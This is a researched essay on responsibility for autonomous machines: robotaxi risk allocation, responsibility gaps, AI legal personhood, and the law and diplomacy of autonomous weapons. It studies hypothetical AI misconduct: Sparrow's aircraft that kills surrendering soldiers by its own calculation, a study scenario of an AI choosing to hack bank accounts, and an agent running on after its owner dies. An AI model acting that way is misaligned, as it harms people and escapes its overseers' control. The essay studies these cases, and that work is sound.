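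Other researchers are using trial and error to train software to distribute risk among road users. The system in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) learns from penalties for high average risk, large differences between people's risks, and rare but catastrophic outcomes. It treats all road users alike, though its designers say they could give vulnerable ones extra protection. Outsiders may find it harder to see how such a system balances these aims than to read the weights in a formula.

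Experts who took part in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) also raised concerns about more than crashes. One wanted cars to adjust how they merge and cross junctions to protect both their occupants and vulnerable road users. Another worried that lanes reserved for automated vehicles would exclude people who could not afford one, an unfairness that a vehicle's planning software cannot correct.

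The German commission wanted guidance on programming to be public and open to independent review, and Lütge suggested that a neutral body keep a catalogue of test scenarios. Regulators could start with ordinary driving scenarios. Without seeing any source code, they could compare how companies distribute risk among road users by measuring how much room each company's cars leave for cyclists and how much they slow down to do so.

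## Who is morally responsible for what an autonomous machine does?

Engineers who decide how much room a car leaves for cyclists should be able to defend that decision. It is harder to say who should answer for something a machine learned to do without anyone choosing it. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in such cases, and they call this a responsibility gap.

### Matthias's argument

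In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias imagined a robot dog that experiments with ways of walking. It finds that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. In outline, Matthias argues:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
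2. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers if it does not work as specified, and the user answers for the rest.
3. A learning machine keeps changing its behaviour in use, so neither the maker nor the user can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that people lack.
5. For some of the harm it causes, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

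Matthias illustrates the ordinary case with a candle. If someone uses a candle properly and it burns down their house, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. He also thinks society cannot reasonably give up learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.

The argument is strongest for machines that learn while people are using them. Robotaxi companies generally train their software beforehand and test each version before release, so they keep more control than the maker of the robot dog.

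It also matters how precisely a maker has to predict the harm. Matthias points out that even if 97 per cent of elevators run close to their best performance, this does not rule out errors or show who is responsible for one. But people are often responsible for harm they could foresee only in general terms. For example, a driver who hits someone while reading messages is responsible even though they could not have known whom they would hit.

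### Sparrow's killer robot

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

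The programmers of an autonomous weapon are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the armed forces that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, whoever used it accepted that risk. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the programmers' work. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

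Sparrow argues against holding the commanding officer responsible for a weapon that really selects its own targets. The officer's orders influence what the weapon does without determining it, so the officer would be answering for choices they did not control. The officer may seem a better candidate because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target, but a shell that misses has not selected its own target.

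He then considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. He argues that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering, so destroying a machine that feels nothing does not punish it. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. The comparison partly weakens his argument. Most people think a commander who sends children into battle does a serious wrong, and international law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15. The commander may not control each killing but is responsible for creating the danger.

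*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, rejects the argument as incoherent because it requires the weapon to make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If the weapon is not responsible, the decisions belong to the people who designed and deployed it.

### Five kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps. They distinguish four:

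- **Culpability:** something goes wrong, but nobody deserves blame because nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented it.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain what they did with a system's help, such as a doctor who cannot give the reasons for a computer-assisted diagnosis.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens, often because a private company supplied the software.
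- **Active responsibility:** people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Machine learning is not the only cause. Large organisations produced similar gaps long before it existed, because so many people contributed to each decision.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher adds a fifth gap, the retribution gap. He cites experiments in which people punish wrongdoers in proportion to what they deserve, sometimes even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish, but often neither the robot nor its makers will deserve it.

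Danaher argues that people whose desire to punish goes unsatisfied may punish a scapegoat. That is his reply to someone who believes in punishing only the guilty and might see no problem here, since nobody guilty escapes. People may also attack the machines. After Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, people in a nearby city threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, although nobody can be sure that her death was the reason.

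### One accident and five gaps

Suppose the robotaxi that broke Anna's leg had learned from millions of trips that a certain pattern of light on a wet road is usually a puddle. That night the pattern came from her reflective coat. The company had tested the car in the rain and followed every rule.

| Gap | What is missing | Does compensation close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | No |
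| Moral accountability | An engineer who can tell Anna why the car turned | No |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain why the car was allowed on the road | No |
| Active responsibility | Someone who saw it as their job to look for such errors | Partly, because the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to appoint someone |
| Retribution | Someone who deserves the punishment Anna wants to see | No |

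Danaher accepts that strict liability or an insurance fund can pay Anna's bills, but neither gives her someone who deserves punishment, so he thinks the retribution gap is harder to close than the gap in compensation.

The gaps do not always occur together. If each team at the company assumed another team was checking reflective clothing, there was a gap in active responsibility. But in that case a manager probably deserves some blame for the confusion, so the gap in culpability is smaller.

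The gaps also differ in how far people can close them. Better records would help the engineer explain the accident, and a legislature could require officials to publish their reasons for authorising the car. But if everyone acted reasonably, better records would not make anyone guilty.

### Answering for the decision to release

Companies that make learning machines know the machines will sometimes do things nobody intended, and choose to sell them anyway. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a seller may be responsible for that choice if it does not properly warn buyers of the dangers. Danaher discusses a stronger proposal, which he associates with the computer scientist Thomas Hellström, that senior managers answer for their robots much as military commanders answer for their troops. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that the military chain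 of command can settle who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

This reply identifies someone who must justify the decision to release the cars, but that person may be able to do so. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 people over some distance, and the company's cars injure 18 over the same distance. The managers can say that they knew the cars would injure people, released them because human drivers would injure more, and were right to do so. If that is true, Anna has little reason to blame them.

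The reply is much stronger against a company that ignored a warning or skipped a cheap test. Its managers could not have predicted Anna's exact accident, but they took an unreasonable risk of accidents like it. Many supposed responsibility gaps probably disappear once investigators look at the decision to release the machine.

### Blaming the company

Sometimes an organisation does something seriously wrong even though no individual in it does. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but prosecutors obtained no manslaughter convictions.

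In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake and can control which option it takes. A robotaxi company meets these conditions. It has procedures for gathering evidence about safety, and its board can keep a car off the road. Blaming the company also gives its members a reason to improve those procedures.

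This deals well with cases like Uber's in Tempe, where many small failings added up to a serious one. It does not help when the company took every reasonable precaution, because then the group is as innocent as its members. It may also leave people unsatisfied. Danaher points to the 2008 financial crisis, after which many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as the banks.

### Taking responsibility without fault

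The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault. People would try to console the driver, but they would think it strange if the driver felt no worse than a bystander, because the driver has a connection to the death that does not depend on blame.

Several philosophers apply this idea to AI. Trystan Goetze (2022) argues that developers are morally entangled with what their systems do and should take responsibility for it, even when they are not to blame. Maximilian Kiener (2022) argues that a person who declares themselves answerable for harm an AI system has caused can become so, much as a person who makes a promise takes on a duty. He rejects the stronger idea that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever a weapon does, and this seems right because volunteering for punishment does not make someone guilty.

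A senior engineer could visit Anna, explain what the company knows, apologise and promise to report back when it has corrected the fault. This would do much to close the gap in moral accountability and might matter more to her than a prosecution.

This approach is weak because taking responsibility is voluntary and a company can choose someone junior to do it. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless organisations assign responsibility to particular roles. A rule requiring a named senior manager to answer to injured people would avoid both problems, although an apology the law requires may mean less than a voluntary one.

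### Could a gap be harmless, or even welcome?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some responsibility gaps will exist but deny that they are always a problem. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise their argument, bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and people accept that nobody is to blame. The same can be true of robots if their makers reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person, and keep the failure rate as low as the technology allows. Peter Königs (2022) goes further and questions whether anyone has shown what is bad about these gaps.

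Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, while nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI. This is a good objection to complacency, but courts and regulators can develop such standards, and work on safety cases and careful driving has begun to do so for cars.

In a later paper, Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because a person does something terrible whichever option they take. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may suffer for years over the choice. Letting a machine choose could spare people that burden.

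It would also make human choices easier to hide. If a hospital's software favours younger patients, somebody selected the data or the goal that led to this. The doctor may deserve relief from guilt, but the hospital should still have to defend how the software chooses.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, approach the problem mathematically. They prove that in some groups of people and machines, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions:

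- Only those whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility.
- Nobody's share is greater than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem applies to groups in which people and machines influence each other in a loop. It assumes that each machine mixes behaviour its human supervisor would approve with behaviour of its own, and that the loop settles into a stable pattern. A machine's autonomy, *a*, is the probability that it does something its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer.

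For outcomes that arise from the loop, each member's share can be at most 1 − *a*, where *a* belongs to the least autonomous machine in it. If the smallest loop has *n* members, the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). This is less than 1 whenever

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

Suppose a robotaxi and a remote assistant keep exchanging questions and answers, so *n* is 2 and the limit is 0.5. If both parts of the car's autonomy are 0.8, *a* is 0.64. Each of the two can then bear at most 36 per cent of the responsibility, so at least 28 per cent belongs to nobody. More audits would help only if they reduced the car's autonomy. If people review a machine's output but the machine doesn't respond to them, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply.

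Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 simulated groups, which confirms the mathematics but not that the model describes real organisations. The main weakness is the condition about probability, which conflates how likely a harm was with how much of it someone must answer for. If someone loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it, fires at a stranger and kills them, the condition limits the shooter's responsibility to 17 per cent because the chance of death was one in six. Nearly everyone would hold the shooter fully responsible.

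Tibebu and Shemtaga also acknowledge that their impossibility result no longer holds if the group as a whole can be responsible. Their theorem is therefore a better argument for holding companies responsible than for concluding that nobody is responsible.

### How people divide blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a story in which an AI system stole money by hacking into bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 participants each read one of three versions of the story and rated how much the AI and its user were to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

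| What the user told the AI to do | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Make money | 74 | 50 |
| Nothing of the kind; the AI chose the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the method itself, but choosing the goal as well did not increase the blame further. The average scores in each row add up to more than 100, so participants did not treat blame as a fixed amount to divide. This counts against the theorem's requirement that shares of responsibility add up to 100 per cent.

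In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story included the AI's developer, they judged the user to be less of a cause, but did not judge the AI to be less of one.

Studies of whom people blame when automated vehicles are involved have conflicting results. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies in which people blamed the automated system more than the human. But in 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more. The details of a story seem to matter a great deal, so lawyers for both sides will have an interest in how they present them.

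Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 3,500 people and found that many wanted to punish automated agents, even though they did not think these agents had mental states or that punishment would achieve its purpose. Danaher sees a danger in this tendency to blame machines, because companies could design robots that attract blame the companies deserve. Making robots look more human might be enough, since one study he cites found that people held humanoid robots more responsible than other robots.

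### "Electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually creating a new legal status for robots. Under it, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission did not propose such a status.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed legal personality for robots in an open letter in 2018. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do, and they rejected each legal model for it. They said that treating robots like natural persons would give them human rights, and that company law assumes there are people who direct the company. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use the new status to escape liability. In 2020 the European Parliament changed its position and declared that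 AI systems have no legal personality.

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and natural features such as rivers. In 2025 an Ohio legislator proposed a bill that would deny AI systems personhood and also stop them from marrying, owning property or managing companies. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), the law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has addressed the question.

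### Legal personality as a way to pay claims

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as owning property and making contracts. Companies have it although they feel nothing, and most countries deny it to animals, which can suffer. A country could therefore give a machine legal personality without deciding whether the machine is conscious or can do wrong.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing legal personhood into separate rights and duties and assigning only the useful ones. For example, a machine might be liable for damage but have no right to vote. The paper's main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. The paper compares it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim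 when the owner is abroad or unknown.

Alexander and colleagues explain that when a court hears a case against a ship or a cargo, it is exercising power over someone's property, not holding the object responsible. The comparison with ships therefore does not establish that a machine must be a person, and a state that bans AI personhood could still let its courts seize a robot and sell it. Software is harder to seize than a ship because someone can copy it to another country in seconds.

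*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes using ordinary company law. An AI system would act through an operating company with its own assets and a limited purpose, and a holding company under human control would own the operating company. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. The American bans might not apply to this arrangement, since the legal person would be the company, not the machine.

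Whether separate legal status for an AI would help injured people depends on who pays when the operating company runs out of money. They may go unpaid unless the holding company must pay everything, in which case the AI's separate status adds little for them. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a pedestrian injured by a taxi claimed that its owner had divided a fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. Each cab carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The court held that dividing the business this way was not enough to make the owner pay personally.

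Suppose each robotaxi were a separate legal person with £10,000 of insurance, and one of them owed Anna £40,000. Even if the court also sold the car for £15,000, she would be £15,000 short. She is better off with the claim that British and German law already provide against the taxi firm's insurer. Legal personality could be useful for a machine with no identifiable owner, but only if somebody had to fund or insure the machine before it began operating.

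None of these arrangements would make the machine morally responsible. A company's bank account can pay a debt without being to blame for it, and so could a robot's. Sparrow argues that a machine could be responsible only if it could suffer in a way that gave people reason to pity it. Its owners would then owe it some of the consideration they owe a person, so they could not treat it as mere equipment.

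## May a machine choose whom to kill?

Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Even if somebody could, it might still be wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill. Governments have discussed the question under a UN weapons convention for 13 years without agreeing on new binding rules. Meanwhile, armies have begun using software that finds targets faster than people can check them.

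### Weapons that choose and software that recommends

*Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The operator may still set the type of target in advance. By contrast, a person decides when a remotely operated drone attacks (The Jerusalem Post, *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*).

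By that description, autonomous weapons are decades old. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can detect and fire at incoming missiles once the crew has switched it to automatic. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, searches for enemy radar and dives into it. Both target objects, although people may be near the radar.

There is much less evidence of autonomous attacks on people. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to their operator. Some newspapers called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon. But the panel did not establish that the drones had attacked without that link or that they had killed anyone, and the manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack.

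In Ukraine, some drones keep following a target after jamming cuts their radio link, but a pilot has usually chosen the target first. Activists say armed drones have struck independently in a few places, though not on a wide scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Other systems only recommend targets. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said that about a tenth of these were mistakes and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

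If the report is right, a person approved each strike, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon and a treaty limited to such weapons would not cover it. But 20 seconds is too short to check much, so the software would have largely decided whom to strike.

### What the laws of war already require

The main rules on attacks are in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, but its three basic rules also bind them as customary law:

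- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

The Protocol also requires its members to review whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. These reviews are usually secret, and a weapon that keeps learning could change after passing review.

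Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to machines because a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors could still charge a commander directly for knowingly launching a weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians. It would be harder to convict a commander who trusted a weapon that had passed its review. The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems wrote that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", which rules out blaming the weapon but does not identify the person to charge.

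### One attack, step by step

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy rocket launchers mounted on lorries. The drone may search 100 square kilometres for two hours. It finds a lorry of the right shape beside a farmhouse, with two people standing next to it.

| Question | What the drone can measure | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lorry a launcher? | Shape, size and heat | Whether it is carrying pipes |
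| Who are the two people? | Their posture, and anything they are holding | Whether they are the crew, farmers or soldiers trying to surrender |
| Would civilian harm be excessive? | The distance to the farmhouse | Who is inside, and how much destroying this launcher matters today |
| Could the attack be less harmful? | Whether the lorry is moving | Whether another unit could stop it later on an empty road |

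A weapon's accuracy in tests does not settle whether a particular use of it is lawful, because the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian also depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. Suppose the drone correctly flags 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary lorries. In an area with 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, it would flag about 9.5 launchers and 20 lorries, so about two-thirds of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. In a desert with 10 launchers and 10 lorries, only about 2 per cent would be civilian.

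Proportionality is harder still. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a family of five is in the farmhouse and would die, the expected number of civilian deaths is one. There is no formula for weighing that against the military advantage of destroying the launcher, which is greater if the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town than if it has run out of rockets.

The commander can make some of these judgements in advance, for example by forbidding attacks within 200 metres of a building, so that the drone only has to measure a distance. This works as long as the commander's assumptions hold. If refugees camp in the open an hour after launch, the drone could attack them without breaking the rule, even though the rule was meant to protect civilians. It would then fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

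### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2023 they asked the expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and reached consensus in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the result a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

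The final text includes an agreed description of these weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control. But Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript of the follow-up meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, both of which the December 2025 draft had covered. Turkey said for the record that the wording on control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript.

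The review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating new rules. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But Russia had blocked the opening session in a dispute over the EU's right to speak, and the conference never formally adopted an agenda, according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

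*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text called only for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Tariq Rauf, a former official of the UN's nuclear agency, gave Deen much the same account of the wording.

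The work will run through 2027 and 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Half empty seems more accurate, because states did not promise that the instrument would be binding or prohibit anything.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has also passed a resolution on these weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does.

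| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The committee figures come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Human Rights Watch (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The Assembly's votes in favour for 2023 and 2024 come from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and the latest count comes from the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states voted in favour in the committee's 2026 vote.

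These resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote for one without supporting a ban. The first mainly asked for a report on states' views. This helps explain why more than 150 states have supported a resolution while about 100 support a binding agreement.

### Where the main parties stand

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants above all to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank but not a house, because a house becomes a military target only if fighters use it. In August 2026 the Red Cross and the UN jointly called for binding rules, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

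The United States relies on existing law and its own policy. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Systems that defend ships or bases against fast attacks are exempt from that review if they do not select people as targets. The department can change or waive the policy without asking Congress. At the UN, American diplomats want to clarify how existing law applies and to let states share their practices voluntarily.

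The United States seems to have hardened its position on military AI. It did not oppose the first two UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. But in November 2025 it voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate told the September meeting that humans should control autonomous weapons but that each state should decide how. The delegate also said these weapons could make attacks more lawful.

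China's position is harder to classify. It supports developing rules under the Convention but abstained on the Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and described them by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. If a weapon needs all five features to fall under the ban, the ban would cover few weapons that any army would want to build.

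Most states that want a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text before the final session weakened it. They could leave the Convention and write a treaty on their own, as other groups did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa, South Korea and India warn that this would split the rules between rival forums.

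A treaty without Russia or the United States would not bind the states now blocking one. It could still discourage manufacturers and banks from supporting such weapons. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states recently left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which suggests that states that join such a ban may also abandon it when they feel threatened.

### Three arguments against

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, because a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life. On this view, a weapon that kills people because they match a stored profile offends their dignity even if it makes no mistakes.

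Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that a soldier who fires a mortar at a map reference does not consider the victims as individuals either. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer bystanders, the people it spared would have good reason to prefer it. This reply is strong but incomplete, because whoever aimed the mortar did decide that those people should come under fire. The dignity argument is most convincing against weapons that find and attack people who match a description, and it is weak against a gun that shoots down missiles. The Red Cross makes roughly the same distinction.

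A second argument is that machines cannot judge context. Software may recognise a rifle but not that its owner is a farmer guarding goats. But soldiers make such mistakes too, and machines may not have this limitation for long, because AI is improving quickly. Commanders can also limit autonomous weapons to places with few civilians, such as the open sea.

The difficulty is knowing when the software is good enough. Waymo could test its cars over millions of miles of ordinary traffic, but no army can collect a similar record of correct decisions to kill. An enemy will also change its behaviour to fool the machine.

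Critics also fear that governments will start wars more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. The 2025 resolution lists this concern, along with miscalculation and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. But cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already let governments attack without risking their own soldiers, and protecting soldiers is good in itself. The danger of miscalculation is more specific to autonomous weapons, because if two countries' weapons respond to each other within seconds, a false alarm could become a battle before either government knows about it.

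### Two arguments in favour

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could follow the laws of war better than people do. A robot does not panic or want revenge, and it can hold its fire because it does not need to protect itself. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

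The survey shows much room for improvement, but not that the weapon must choose its own targets. Someone operating a drone from a distant base is also in no danger, and software can warn them when an attack looks unlawful. Soldiers sometimes refuse criminal orders, whereas a machine would carry out a massacre if its commander set the target profile that way. As with driverless cars, one software fault could affect every weapon that runs the same code.

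The second argument is that some attacks come too fast for people to approve each shot. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second that appears on radar 20 kilometres away will arrive in about 67 seconds. A crew might manage to approve one shot in that time, but not shots at a dozen missiles from different directions.

This is a very good argument for automatic defence against missiles, though even that carries risks. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The argument is poor for weapons sent to search for people over several hours, when there is usually time to ask someone. Jamming is a better argument for autonomous attack, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive a person's decision. Even then, the commander could program the drone to attack only the target a person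 has already chosen and otherwise to return.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic, an American AI company, to let the military use its model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence but argued that current models were not reliable enough to control them.

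The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

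The Pentagon is right that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. But a supplier has good reason to refuse to sell its product for a task it believes the product will fail at, and the government can buy from someone else. "Any lawful purpose" also excludes little, because no treaty or American statute specifically bans fully autonomous weapons. Apart from the general laws of war, the limit would be a directive that the department can rewrite.

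### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible. Officers had apparently relied on old data that still listed the school as part of the neighboring naval base.

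The part AI played remains disputed. In the first 24 hours of the war, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude. In November, *Newsweek* described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

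Old data could have caused this strike without AI, since an officer with a paper map can make the same mistake. But the pace of targeting may have made the mistake harder to catch. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had split the checking, they would have had about 29 minutes for each target, though planners probably prepared many of them beforehand. The Pentagon could settle much of the argument by publishing the date of the last image anyone checked, what the software recommended and how long a person spent reviewing it.

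According to the published accounts, no autonomous weapon was involved, so the treaty under discussion in Geneva would not have applied. The duty of precaution did apply, and it covers commanders whether they act on a software recommendation or a map.

### Armed police robots

The laws of war do not govern ordinary policing. Police face stricter limits and may generally kill only to stop a serious and immediate threat to someone.

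In July 2016 police in Dallas, Texas, cornered a gunman who had killed five officers. After negotiations failed, they attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the explosive. This was probably the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. An officer controlled the robot throughout, so it was not autonomous.

A 2021 California law requires local elected officials to approve their police force's policy on military equipment, including robots. In November 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill as a last resort. After protests, it reversed the decision a week later and prohibited such use pending further review. Oakland police also discussed arming a robot with a shotgun in 2022 but dropped the idea. Since 2015, North Dakota has allowed police drones to carry weapons such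 as tear gas, but not lethal ones.

Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots or help customers do so. The promise binds only those companies, and a police force can still attach an explosive to a robot it already owns, as the Dallas police did.

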